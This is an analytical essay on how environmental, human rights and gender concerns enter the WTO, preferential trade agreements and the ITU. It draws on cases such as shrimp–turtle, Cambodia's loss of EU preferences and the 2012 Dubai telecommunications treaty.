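Countries with more shares in the World Bank have more votes, and the largest shareholder got a climate target removed that most members wanted to keep. At the WTO, any of the more than 160 members can block a decision, including one to take up a new concern. Governments there decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member present at the meeting formally objects. The founding agreement lets them vote when consensus fails, but they hardly ever do.

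The WTO's staff can do little to help. The organisation does not lend, so it has no projects to label or improve, and only its members can propose changes to its rules. In the 2000s one senior official recalled urging American and Canadian visitors to get their governments to propose something on gender, but no proposal ever came. Members have also tended to negotiate many subjects as one package, with nothing settled until everything is. A government that dislikes a clause on women's rights can then hold up a deal on farm subsidies until the clause is dropped.

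Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Since then, members have had to adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Judges could therefore bring a concern such as the environment into trade law over members' objections.

### Openings in the rules

The WTO says it has no specific agreement on the environment. It also has none on human rights or gender, so advocates for all three have had to rely on provisions in agreements written for trade.

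- The preamble to the 1994 agreement that set up the WTO. In it, governments named sustainable development and environmental protection among their aims. It creates no duties, but judges can use it to interpret the rules.
- Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on trade in goods. It allows a member to break trade rules for listed reasons, such as protecting public morals, human or animal health, or "exhaustible natural resources", or keeping out goods made by prisoners. The member must not discriminate unjustifiably between countries or use the exception as disguised protection.
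- Waivers, by which members release a government from a rule for a limited time.
- Declarations by ministers, which range from agreed interpretations of a treaty to statements of goodwill by some of the members.

Article XX does not mention human rights by name. Some governments wanted a "social clause" that would have let members restrict trade over labour standards. Developing countries saw it as a threat to their low-wage advantage, and in 1996 ministers left labour standards to the International Labour Organization.

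### Shrimp, turtles and the judges

Shrimp trawlers also catch sea turtles, which drown in the nets. American researchers designed a trapdoor that lets turtles escape, and the US government made American trawlers use it. In 1989 Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles, unless US officials certified the exporting country. They applied the ban only to the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic until a US court made them extend it worldwide in 1996. *United States—Shrimp* (Musto and Redgwell, 2017) reports Pakistan's complaint that the value of its shrimp exports to the United States had fallen by about 65%.

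India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a United States ban on imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm sea turtles. The ban plainly broke the GATT's rule against import bans, so the United States relied on the Article XX exception for exhaustible natural resources. A WTO panel, which hears cases first, rejected this defence, reasoning that the trading system would break down if every member made access to its market depend on other countries' policies. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals, overturned that reasoning in 1998 because most of the Article XX exceptions involve some condition of this kind, and the panel's approach would have made them useless.

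The judges then had to decide whether a turtle is an exhaustible natural resource. The complainants argued that negotiators in the 1940s had meant minerals, and that animals reproduce. The Appellate Body answered that species can die out, and that it had to read the words in light of present concerns about the environment. It cited the 1994 preamble and treaties on the sea, biological diversity, migratory species and endangered species. The United States had ratified only the last of these, so it won the point partly because of treaties it had not joined. This goes against the prediction that outside commitments influence a host body only where its members have accepted them. The judges treated the treaties as evidence of what the words had come to mean, not as binding obligations.

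The ban still failed because of how American officials applied it. They demanded essentially the same programme from every country, whatever its conditions. They turned away shrimp caught with the approved trapdoor if it came from the waters of an uncertified country. They gave exporters around the Caribbean three years to adapt but gave the Asian countries four months, and they negotiated seriously only with the Caribbean group.

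After losing the case, the United States kept the ban under Section 609 but made it fairer by rewriting the guidelines to accept programmes of comparable effect. It also began talks on turtles with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body found that a serious effort to negotiate was enough, even without an agreement.

The ruling changed how a powerful importer treated its suppliers, which is an outcome and not only an output. It is weaker evidence that turtles benefited. Musto and Redgwell note that an American appeals court later concluded, from the history of Section 609, that Congress had mainly wanted to protect the domestic shrimp industry. The Appellate Body had not examined that motive.

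Thailand and Pakistan had won, but they attacked the reasoning when members met to adopt the ruling. According to the WTO's *Minutes of meeting* (1998), Thailand's delegate accused the judges of rewriting a carefully negotiated bargain, and suggested that they might soon find human beings to be an exhaustible natural resource. Neither country could have stopped the ruling without the agreement of every other member, including the United States. The foreword to Srivastava and Ahuja's *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence* (2002) objected that developing countries lack the money and expertise to litigate such cases, and called for negotiation instead. This objection is serious, and litigation also favours countries with large markets, since a Pakistani ban on American shrimp would not have put pressure on Congress.

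### What ended in December 2019

The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, and WTO members appoint them by consensus. From 2017 the United States refused to agree to any appointment. By December 2019 only one judge was left, whose term ended a year later. Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can keep a ruling from taking legal force by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States has done this with a ruling on its own tax credits, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, a news item posted by SUFE, a university in Shanghai.

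On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States again refused. It accuses the Appellate Body of creating new rights and obligations, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Thailand and Pakistan made much the same complaint in 1998 about a ruling that helped the United States.

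If the shrimp dispute had arisen today, it would have ended with the panel. The United States could have blocked the panel's ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, and its ban would have stayed in its original, rigid form. The panel's narrow view of Article XX would have had no legal force, but it would also have gone uncorrected. A government that wants to restrict imports for environmental reasons now has less to fear from the WTO, and its trading partners have less protection if it does so unfairly. Some members, not including the United States, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, which partly preserves the old route.

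The consensus rule allowed one determined government to close the only route by which a concern could enter the WTO without every member's consent.

### Petersmann and Alston

The shrimp ruling raised the question of whether human rights could enter trade law in the same way. In 2002 the trade lawyer Ernst-Ulrich Petersmann argued in the *European Journal of International Law* that they should. He pointed out that all WTO members had human rights obligations, and thought judges and negotiators should interpret trade rules in light of those obligations. He also saw trade rules as protecting individuals, because they limit a government's power to discriminate and to stop people buying and selling across borders. His model was Europe, where judges had turned the market freedoms in the Community's treaties into rights that people could enforce in national courts. He wanted the UN and other worldwide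 organisations to build human rights into their law in a similar way.

Philip Alston, who later attacked the World Bank for ignoring human rights, replied to Petersmann in the same journal, urging resistance to the "merger and acquisition" of human rights by trade law. He argued that people have human rights because of their dignity, whereas trade law gives traders rights because doing so helps the economy. If trade lawyers treated the two as equivalent, he warned, freedom of contract and property would gain importance at the expense of the rights to food, health or a fair wage. He also thought Europe was a poor model for the WTO, which has no parliament and no tradition of protecting rights. Petersmann answered that Alston had misread him and that he too started from human dignity.

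They disagreed more about who would define human rights in trade than about whether those rights should matter. This is consistent with Alston's position on the World Bank, which he wanted to follow existing human rights law. He feared that the WTO would write its own version.

Neither the integration that Petersmann hoped for nor the takeover that Alston feared has happened in the courts. The Appellate Body never based a ruling on a human rights treaty. It came closest in 2014, when it accepted that the exception for public morals could justify the European Union's ban on seal products, though that case concerned animal welfare.

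### Patents on medicines

Human rights have had more influence at the WTO through negotiation. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, requires members to grant patents on medicines, but it also allows compulsory licences, which let another firm make a patented product without the owner's permission. In 1998, with AIDS killing millions of Africans, drug companies sued South Africa over a law meant to lower the price of medicines, and in 2000 the United States brought a WTO complaint against Brazil's patent law. Campaigners, the World Health Organization and UN human rights bodies took up the issue. The companies and the United States dropped their cases in 2001.

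In November of that year, ministers at Doha adopted a declaration by consensus, agreeing that TRIPS "does not and should not" prevent members from protecting public health and confirming that each government may decide the grounds for a compulsory licence. The United States had itself just considered overriding a patent on an antibiotic for anthrax. Developing countries also had leverage because the United States and Europe needed their consent to start a new round of trade talks, so in this case a package deal helped the health concern.

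The declaration left one problem unsolved. TRIPS required a compulsory licence to serve mainly the domestic market, so a country without drug factories could not easily import cheap copies. In 2003 members waived this restriction, and in 2005 they agreed to make the waiver a permanent amendment, the first to any WTO agreement. It took effect in 2017, once two-thirds of members had accepted it. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) illustrates the uneven acceptance with two neighbours, noting that Côte d'Ivoire applied the amended text while Ghana did not. This makes little practical difference, since the waiver still covers members that have not accepted the amendment.

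Governments have hardly used the system, and only one country, Rwanda, received medicines through it in its first two decades. Rwanda notified the WTO in 2007 that it wanted an HIV drug, and the Canadian firm Apotex shipped about 15 million tablets in 2008 and 2009. Apotex first had to seek a voluntary licence, then apply for a compulsory licence for a fixed quantity, and mark the tablets to prevent resale elsewhere. It said it would not go through the process again.

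The declaration itself, a short political statement that removed governments' fear of a lawsuit, seems to have achieved more than the legal amendment, which took twelve years to come into force. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues counted 100 cases from 2001 to 2016 in which governments had used or considered compulsory licences or similar government-use orders for medicines. Some of these would have happened anyway, and India, the main supplier of cheap HIV drugs, did not have to grant patents on medicines until 2005.

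### The diamond waiver

Rebels in Sierra Leone and Angola paid for their wars with diamonds. Governments in the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough diamonds, agreed to trade them only with one another from 2003. This ban on trade with outsiders appears to break WTO rules. In May 2003 WTO members granted a waiver to eleven governments that had asked for one, including the United States, Japan and Sierra Leone, and they have renewed it since.

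Consensus was easy to reach because no important diamond trader wanted the trade in rebel stones to continue. The WTO also took on no new work, since the scheme's own members issue and check the certificates. The waiver shares the limits of the scheme, which defines conflict diamonds as stones that finance rebels and so leaves out those that government soldiers take by force.

A waiver gives a government more certainty than Article XX, because a court may interpret that article against the government. But asking for a waiver can suggest that the measure would otherwise be illegal, which weakens the case of anyone who later relies on Article XX to defend a human rights measure. The members dealt with this by stating that the waiver did not prejudge whether such measures were lawful without it.

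### Women in trade talks

The WTO took up gender much later than the World Bank did. The WTO is not part of the UN system, so the UN's 1997 instruction to mainstream gender did not apply to it. Relations with women's groups were also bad. Many of these groups opposed the free trade that the WTO exists to promote, and in the 1990s WTO officials assumed that anyone who raised gender was against the organisation.

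At the Buenos Aires ministerial conference in December 2017, 118 members and observers signed a Declaration on Trade and Women's Economic Empowerment. They promised to exchange experience, analyse how their trade policies affect women and collect better data. The declaration is not binding and is not a WTO decision, so it did not need consensus. The United States and India did not sign. More than 160 women's organisations also rejected it, arguing that it would make trade rules that harm women look feminist.

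The signatories, who now number 127, set up an informal working group in 2020. They planned a fuller ministerial declaration for the next conference but put it on hold. In the June 2022 outcome document, which needed every member's consent, members "recognized" women's economic empowerment and took note of the work on it by the WTO and two other agencies, but made no commitments on the subject. The number of signatories had suggested broad support, but the text that all members could accept was much weaker.

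A smaller group of about 70 members achieved more in 2021, when it agreed on rules for licensing service providers, such as engineers and accountants. One rule is that licensing measures must not discriminate between men and women. The members wrote these rules into their own commitments on services, so the gender rule binds them. It is narrow, but another government can enforce it, which is not true of any of the World Bank's gender tags.

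In all of these texts, members treat women as workers, traders and business owners. The World Bank also found this economic language useful, and members' use of it fits Alston's concern that a trade body will accept a right in the form that suits trade.

### Fish and the environment

The strongest environmental result at the WTO is the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which members adopted in June 2022 after two decades of negotiation. It came into force in September 2025. Governments pay fishing fleets billions of dollars a year for fuel, boats and equipment, and much of this money keeps boats at sea when there are too few fish to justify the trip. The agreement bans subsidies for illegal fishing, catching overfished stocks and fishing in parts of the high seas where no regional body manages the stocks.

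The concern fitted the WTO's work because the WTO already dealt with subsidies. The WTO can also rely on coastal states and regional fisheries bodies to decide whether a stock is overfished or a boat has broken the law. Their findings trigger the duty to stop paying subsidies.

If a government buys fuel for 100 trawlers and a coastal state catches two of them fishing illegally, the government must stop paying for those two. It may keep paying for the other 98, even if a fleet of that size will exhaust a stock that is still healthy. Members could not agree on rules against subsidies that build up excessive fleets, which many scientists consider the larger problem.

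They set themselves a deadline instead. Under Article 12, the agreement ends in September 2029, four years after it came into force, unless members have adopted comprehensive rules or the General Council, their main decision-making body between conferences, decides otherwise. Both normally need consensus, so a single objector could let the agreement lapse, even though 119 members had accepted it by the end of March 2026, according to eTrade for all's *Ministers exchange views on key WTO topics, consider paths forward at MC14*.

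Groups of members have also worked on environmental issues without the rest. Forty-six members negotiated from 2014 to remove tariffs on products such as solar panels and wind turbines, but the talks collapsed in December 2016 over which products to include. Since 2020, coalitions have discussed trade and sustainability, plastic pollution and fossil fuel subsidies. So far they have produced statements, surveys and lists of voluntary measures, but no binding limits. Even a binding agreement among some members would need every member's consent to become part of the WTO's rulebook.

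### The Yaoundé conference

At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, India vetoed the addition of an agreement on investment in developing countries, although the agreement would bind only those who joined. *WTO's MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines* (Srivastava, 2026), a commentary by a former Indian trade official, defends the veto as protecting the consensus system but advises India not to stand alone. A serious argument for the veto is the fear among smaller countries that groups of rich members will write rules among themselves and later press everyone else to accept them.

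The conference ended without a ministerial declaration or a work programme on reform. Members also failed to renew a 28-year-old ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions. The United States wanted a long extension and Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). Consensus usually protects existing rules, but it lets any member end a temporary rule by refusing to renew it. The fisheries agreement could end in the same way.

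Members had also long agreed not to bring cases under TRIPS against measures that break no rule but deprive a trading partner of benefits it expected. Health campaigners value this temporary agreement because it protects policies such as price controls on drugs. IEP Bocconi's *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future* lists it among the matters ministers left unsettled.

Ministers did adopt decisions on small economies and on helping developing countries meet food safety and technical standards, and they agreed to continue the fisheries talks. Cameroon later complained that most ministers leave such conferences after about two days, before the decisions are made. Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe point out in *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (Trade β Blog, 2026) that members have tried and failed to fix this before.

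Talks on reform resumed in Geneva. In Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), Ungphakorn and Wolfe find that members have not narrowed their differences since 2022, even on what needs reforming. Members broadly agree that the WTO should keep deciding by consensus.

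## Rights, gender and climate clauses in trade agreements

Governments that cannot win consensus for a concern at the WTO can write it into a smaller trade agreement. The number of these agreements grew from about 50 in the early 1990s to roughly 300 by 2020. Members cut tariffs for one another by more than the WTO requires, so a large importer can offer lower tariffs and later withdraw them, which a human rights body cannot do. Because only some agreements contain a given clause, researchers can statistically compare those with and without it, which they can't do with a single World Bank target.

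### What governments commit to

Some clauses only state an aim. Canada and South Korea, for example, agreed that each "should encourage" companies to adopt standards of social responsibility voluntarily. A government can hardly break such a promise. Others create a duty and let one side take the other's breach to arbitration. The US-Peru agreement requires Peru to name an office with enough authority and staff to investigate breaches of its forest laws. A third kind makes the benefits of the agreement depend on conduct, so that one side can suspend them if the other tortures prisoners or annuls an election. The EU uses this kind of clause to write human rights into its agreements. It attaches similar conditions to the lower tariffs it grants poorer countries without asking for tariff cuts in return.

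*Deep Trade Agreements, Development Assistance and Sustainability Goals* (Francois, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 agreements with enforceable environmental clauses and 50 with enforceable labour clauses, but only 2 with enforceable civil rights clauses. It treats a clause as enforceable if its wording is precise and the agreement does not exclude it from dispute settlement. None of the EU's 16 agreements with civil rights clauses meets this definition, although the EU can suspend benefits under many of its agreements. Other researchers count the power to suspend benefits as enforcement, which can partly explain why their results differ.

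### Less repression, on average

Hafner-Burton, in *Trading Human Rights* (2005), asked whether governments repress their people less after joining a trade agreement with "hard" human rights standards, meaning that the agreement's benefits depend on respect for human rights. She called all other standards "soft". She measured repression in 176 countries from 1976 to 2001 on a five-point scale of political terror, based on Amnesty International's annual reports. At the fourth level, murder, disappearances and torture are a common part of life. She estimated how likely a country was to move up or down the scale in the following year, controlling for its current level, wealth, trade, population density and degree of democracy.

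For a country at the fourth level, belonging to a hard agreement raised the chance of some improvement the next year by about six percentage points, to roughly 50%, and lowered the chance of further decline from 9% to 7%. Countries rarely moved more than one step. Neither soft agreements nor the UN treaties on torture and on civil and political rights had a significant effect.

She also described cases in which a reform followed a threat or a suspension. Rwanda belonged to the Lomé Convention, the European Community's agreement with a group of developing countries, mostly former colonies. After the Rwandan army attacked a refugee camp, the European Commission withheld money from a 22 million ECU reconstruction package (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro). In 1995 the government agreed to prosecute those responsible, and the payments resumed. The pressure came from withholding aid provided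 under the trade agreement, not from tariffs, and France continued to give Rwanda its own aid. The Commission also considered banning imports from Pakistan over child labour. It never imposed the ban, but Pakistan passed a law against child labour.

Hafner-Burton did not claim that this always works. Sanctions did not change the Zimbabwean government's behavior, and European governments were unwilling to press China or Russia, as one would expect if enforcement depends on powerful members. The United States granted trade benefits to Côte d'Ivoire for minor progress on workers' rights, while serious abuses of civil and political rights continued.

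### Who signs such agreements

Governments choose which agreements to sign, so simple comparisons of countries with and without human rights clauses are unreliable. Suppose 100 countries sign trade agreements. Fifty have reforming governments, and 60% of those will reduce repression over the next few years whatever they sign. The other fifty are hard-line, and only 10% of them will. Suppose also that a human rights clause has no effect, but reformers are more willing to accept one. Countries with the clause would still reduce repression more often than countries without it.

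| | Reduced repression, with clause | Reduced repression, without clause |
|---|---|---|
| Reforming governments | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Hard-line governments | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All governments | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The bottom row alone wrongly suggests that the clause more than doubled the rate of improvement. Comparing reformers with other reformers removes this error. In practice, researchers cannot see who is a reformer and have to guess from things they can measure, such as elections.

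Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, argued that Hafner-Burton had made this error. A government that expects to abuse people has no reason to accept a clause that could reduce its trade. They collected data on 249 agreements and first reproduced her result. They then paired each of the 1,377 country-years (one country in one year) under a hard agreement with one without, choosing pairs with similar levels of trade and democracy and similar records of ratifying human rights treaties. In the paired data, the effect of hard agreements was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

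Their explanation for this is weaker than the result. They contrast the EU's agreement with Chile, which had a hard clause, and its agreement with Egypt, which they say did not mention human rights. But Egypt's agreement makes respect for human rights an essential element, as do the EU's other Mediterranean agreements, and Hafner-Burton classes that group as hard. The EU treats the clause as standard text. Francois and colleagues cite research showing that about a third of trade agreements copy at least 80% of their wording from an earlier one, which leaves a developing country little room to choose.

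Selection can still happen earlier, when the EU and its partners decide whether to have an agreement at all, and Spilker and Böhmelt did not model that step. Hafner-Burton's result held when she tried to correct for selection with a different statistical method, but Spilker and Böhmelt regard such methods as unreliable because they rest on assumptions that no one can check. Their own estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Hard clauses may therefore reduce repression slightly, but the statistical evidence does not establish that they do.

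### Counting lost trees from space

Selection can also make an effective clause look ineffective. Negotiators are most likely to ask for a forest clause where they fear that trade will destroy forest, so forest loss may be higher under agreements with the clause than under those without it, even if the clause reduces the loss.

Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, dealt with this in four steps.

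1. They took satellite estimates of forest loss in 193 countries for each year from 2001 to 2014 and added up the loss across all members of each agreement. If clearing merely moved from one member to another, the total would not change.
2. They estimated how likely each agreement was to contain a clause on forests or biodiversity. An algorithm picked the useful predictors from a long list that included the members' forest cover, wildlife, region and earlier agreements.
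3. They matched 35 agreements that had such a clause with 10 that were similarly likely to have one but did not.
4. They compared how forest loss changed in each group once the agreements took effect.

In the matched comparison, yearly forest loss rose by about 23% under trade agreements without a clause and hardly rose under those with one. When Abman and colleagues compared all the agreements without matching them, the clauses appeared to increase forest loss by about 7%.

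The benefit was concentrated in tropical developing countries with many species. A plausible explanation for the benefit is that the clauses limited the expansion of farmland. Harvested area grew by 5% without a clause and did not grow with one, although farm output still rose somewhat. This is the best evidence that putting a concern into a trade agreement changed the problem itself, and not just what governments wrote or did.

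However, it depends heavily on ten comparison agreements. The data cannot show whether governments carried out the clauses, and the method would miss forest clearing that moved to a country outside the agreement. The published version, Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2024), is slightly more cautious, describing the evidence as "plausibly causal" and saying that the clauses offset "almost entirely" the extra forest loss. Agreements with a special procedure for environmental disputes did no better than those that relied on the general one, which is hard to square with the view that sanctions make the clauses effective.

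### A wider search that found little

Francois and colleagues looked for effects in more than 120 countries on many outcomes, including pollution, wildlife, labour rules, free expression and women's political participation. They compared each developing country that signed a clause with a weighted mix of countries that had signed trade agreements without it, choosing the weights so that both followed the same trend beforehand.

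Enforceable clauses produced almost no detectable change. Of about 45 estimates, only two were even weakly significant, no more than chance would produce, and both showed outcomes getting worse. Unenforceable clauses did no better on labour or civil rights. In agreements that did not involve the EU, unenforceable environmental clauses were associated with higher carbon emissions relative to the size of the economy, a difference equal to 37% of the average. In *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements*, a summary of the work, Francois and colleagues suggest that growth in economic activity after the agreements explains such results. Growth can't fully explain them, because the comparison countries had signed trade agreements too.

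Their study does not refute the forest result, because it grouped all environmental clauses together and measured the share of land under forest, which changes slowly. Abman and colleagues looked only at clauses on forests and biodiversity, and measured the trees lost each year. A specific duty covering something satellites can measure may work even where a general promise to protect the environment does not. It is equally possible that the forest result would shrink in a larger sample.

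### Cambodia loses part of its access

The EU's Everything But Arms scheme lets the poorest countries export anything except weapons to the EU without duties or quotas. Cambodia joined in 2001. The EU's imports from Cambodia grew from €0.25 billion in 2000 to €4.6 billion in 2019, and most of them were clothes and shoes. *The European Union's Withdrawal of Trade Preferences for Cambodia* (Tanaka 2021) recounts how part of this access ended.

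Before the 2018 election, a Cambodian court dissolved the main opposition party, and 5,007 local councillors lost their seats. In February 2019 the European Commission opened a procedure to withdraw Cambodia's trade preferences. It monitored the country for six months, sent the government its findings and considered the reply. In February 2020 it decided to restore normal tariffs on sugar, travel goods and some clothes and shoes from August 2020. The European Commission's *Commission decides to partially withdraw Cambodia's preferential access to the EU market* (2020) put the trade affected at about one-fifth of Cambodia's yearly exports to the EU, or €1 billion. The Commission kept the other preferences in place partly to protect workers.

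Tanaka compared clothes and shoes that lost their tariff preferences with those that kept them. Exporters rushed out shipments in July 2020, just before the tariffs rose, and from August imports of the affected goods fell by 33.6%.

The political result was much smaller. The European Commission's *Cambodia loses duty-free access to the EU market over human rights concerns* (2020) reports "tangible progress" on labour rights and on land disputes in the sugar industry before the Commission withdrew the preferences. GSP Hub's *Cambodia* records only limited progress since then on political rights, the main reason for the withdrawal. The 2023 election again excluded important parts of the opposition.

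Meeting the EU's demands would have meant letting rivals compete for power, and Cambodia's rulers probably valued their hold on power more than duty-free access for a fifth of the country's exports to the EU. Cambodia also had other buyers, and in 2023 the United States took 38% of its exports while the EU took 14%. EU imports from Cambodia that year were €4.8 billion, slightly above their 2019 level. Sanctions seem more likely to work on matters where a government can easily give way, such as a land dispute. Cambodia had also ratified the human rights treaties that the EU invoked, so a lack of shared commitments does not explain the failure.

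### Seventy-four workers in Guatemala

The free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic requires each government to enforce its own labour laws. In 2008 Guatemalan unions and the American union federation AFL-CIO complained to the US government that Guatemalan employers had dismissed workers for organising and that the authorities had not enforced court orders to reinstate them. Atal (2022), in *Globalizing Regulation*, describes this as the first labour case to reach binding arbitration under a trade agreement. The two governments negotiated a plan for better enforcement in 2013. Guatemala did not carry out key parts of it, and the United States returned to arbitration in 2014.

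The panel ruled against the United States in June 2017, nine years after the complaint. According to *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017), the United States had proved that Guatemala failed to enforce court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers. But the agreement covers only a sustained failure to enforce the law "in a manner affecting trade". The panel required proof that the failures had given employers who traded between the two countries a competitive advantage, which the United States had not shown.

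The phrase limited the clause to labour failures that affected competition, so a government could ignore a court order against an illegal dismissal without breaching the agreement. *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021) considers the panel's reading relatively narrow and notes that many other agreements use similar words. American negotiators responded to the case in their agreement with Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, which requires panels to presume that a failure affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise. The agreement also lets the United States act against a single Mexican factory. In the first such case, in 2021, workers at a General Motors plant voted down a contract that an entrenched union had signed, and later elected an independent union.

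### Gender chapters

In 2016, Chile and Uruguay signed the first trade agreement with a separate chapter on gender. Canada and Chile included one in their revised agreement in 2017, and Atal cites research documenting the spread of such chapters since then.

In the Canada–Chile chapter, the two governments recall the commitments on women's rights that they have made elsewhere. They agree to cooperate on matters such as training, finance for women's businesses and better statistics, and set up a committee to oversee the work. The chapter rules out dispute settlement. The later agreement between Canada and Israel allows it only if both governments consent, so the accused government can refuse.

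No government appears to have brought a formal dispute under any gender chapter. The committees hold meetings and workshops and write reports, but it is hard to find evidence that they have changed a tariff, a law or a woman's income. Labour clauses also began as promises not subject to binding arbitration, so one could defend the gender chapters as a first step. But unions pushed for stronger labour clauses for years, partly because their members feared competition from cheaper labour, and no group has a similar commercial interest in enforcing gender chapters.

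### Climate clauses and the Mercosur agreement

Climate clauses are stronger on paper. The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, allows either side to withdraw trade benefits if the other seriously undermines the Paris Agreement. New Zealand was unlikely to do so. This fits Spilker and Böhmelt's argument, which implies that governments accept enforceable clauses where they expect never to need them.

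The evidence is weaker for emissions than for forests. *Environmental outcomes in agriculture* links agreements with more environmental provisions on farming to lower greenhouse gas emissions from farms. Stricter domestic rules and reduced land use explain part of the link, but much of it remains unexplained. A systematic review, *Effects of environmental provisions in international trade agreements on businesses and economies*, reports continuing disagreement about whether such provisions work, and criticism that the EU's sustainability chapters only repeat existing duties.

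The EU's agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, is the hardest test of climate clauses, because cheaper access for beef and soy could speed up forest clearing in Brazil. The agreement makes staying in the Paris Agreement a condition, and a separate EU law bars beef, soy, timber and other goods from recently cleared land. *The EU-Mercosur Deal Comes With Serious Environmental and Social Implications* warns that the agreement's "rebalancing" mechanism could neutralise this law. Under such a mechanism, a government can seek compensation when a measure deprives it of trade it had reason to expect, even if the measure breaks no rule. The mechanism could not strike down the EU's law, but the prospect of paying compensation might lead officials to enforce it less strictly, even though the same agreement contains a climate clause.

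### Conditions as protectionism

Many developing countries regard these conditions as disguised protectionism. In their view, rich countries begin to express concern for workers in poorer countries after losing factories to those countries' lower wages. The history gives this view some support. Atal traces American labour clauses to worries about cheap Mexican labour in the 1990s, and Francois and colleagues describe such provisions as largely non-negotiable for developing countries.

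Even when the motive for these clauses is protectionist, the effect may not be. The Guatemalan unions themselves asked for the case, and the clause required Guatemala only to obey its own law. Protectionist governments would also probably use these clauses often, but governments have mostly left them unused, and neglect has been more common than protectionist misuse. The first US labour arbitration took nine years and the United States lost. When the EU withdrew trade preferences from Cambodia, it exempted four-fifths of the country's exports.

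This reply does not help when an importer sets the condition alone, as the EU did with its deforestation law. Brazilian farmers bear much of the cost of that law and had no say in writing it. The WTO's judges met the same suspicion in the shrimp dispute. They called for serious negotiation with all the exporting countries, which would be a fair test of the EU's law too.

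## Human rights and gender in telecommunications bodies

A trade agreement can protect human rights because one government can withhold lower tariffs from another. Telecommunications bodies have no similar means of pressure, but their decisions can affect rights directly. The engineers and officials who meet there settle how networks operate, and so how easily a government can listen to a call, recognise a face or cut off the internet. They mostly regard these as engineering questions. By contrast, the same bodies took up gender as a question of who attends the meetings and who gets online.

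### Who decides at the ITU

Governments founded the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals, and it is now the UN agency for telecommunications. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 members from industry and universities. Its radiocommunication sector manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits under a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations. The standardization sector writes technical standards, such as those for compressing video. The development sector helps poorer countries build networks and publishes statistics on who uses them.

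Every four years the ITU's member governments hold a Plenipotentiary Conference, where they elect its leaders, set its budget and revise the resolutions that guide its staff. Companies and campaigners may attend as observers but cannot vote (Internet Society, *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026*, 2026). The Internet Society is a non-profit that supports an open internet and opposes an ITU role in running it.

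Engineers, many of them employed by equipment makers and telephone companies, draft standards in study groups. If members class a draft as purely technical, it normally takes effect after a few weeks' notice unless somebody objects. Drafts with implications for policy or regulation go through a slower procedure that requires governments' approval. A draft classed as technical may therefore never reach an official whose job includes human rights. The standards are voluntary, but governments can write them into law or purchasing rules, and countries with few engineers often adopt them unchanged.

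### The right to stop a message

Article 34 of the ITU's Constitution lets a government stop any private telegram, or cut off any other private communication, that appears dangerous to the state's security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The original convention of 1865 had a similar clause. Under Article 35, a government may suspend international service altogether, as long as it notifies the other members through the Secretary-General. The Constitution does not mention human rights, but it recognises the public's right to use the international service and promises to protect the secrecy of messages, with an exception for governments applying their own laws.

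In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 ITU treaty on how operators carry international traffic and pay one another for it. After long argument, they added a sentence to the preamble in which they promise to apply the Regulations "in a manner that respects and upholds their human rights obligations". Some delegations had doubted that a telecommunications treaty was the place for such a commitment.

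African states then proposed a companion sentence recognising the right of member *states* to access international telecommunication services. Its supporters included countries under American sanctions, such as Sudan and Cuba. Iran called for a vote, which is rare at the ITU, and the sentence passed by 77 to 33. The United States, the United Kingdom and others said they would not sign the treaty. They were already unhappy about new articles on network security and spam, which they feared governments would use to control content, and about a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role in the internet. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so on the last day.

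Most of the governments that speak up for human rights online therefore stayed out of the one ITU treaty that mentions them. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and Iran signed, but so did democracies such as Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. The preamble's sentence on human rights also added little for those who signed. It covers only how a government applies these Regulations, it refers to obligations the government already has, and nobody can complain to the ITU about a breach. In November 2019 Iran cut almost the whole country off from the global internet for about a week during protests. Article 34 supports such a shutdown much more clearly than the preamble forbids it.

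The split has continued since the conference, as many countries still apply the 1988 text. In 2026 Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa submitted a paper to the ITU's Council on revising the Regulations again, and African states filed an amendment on the review process two days before the Plenipotentiary Conference opened in Doha, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The Internet Society opposes another treaty conference, partly because it could revive the 2012 dispute.

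### Faces and "New IP"

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. The companies could reasonably argue that cameras and databases from different makers have to work together, and that a standard doesn't require anyone to buy them. Human rights lawyers objected that the drafts went beyond technical specifications to describe uses, such as police identifying people in public places. A government that bought a system built to such a standard could tell critics that it met a UN specification.

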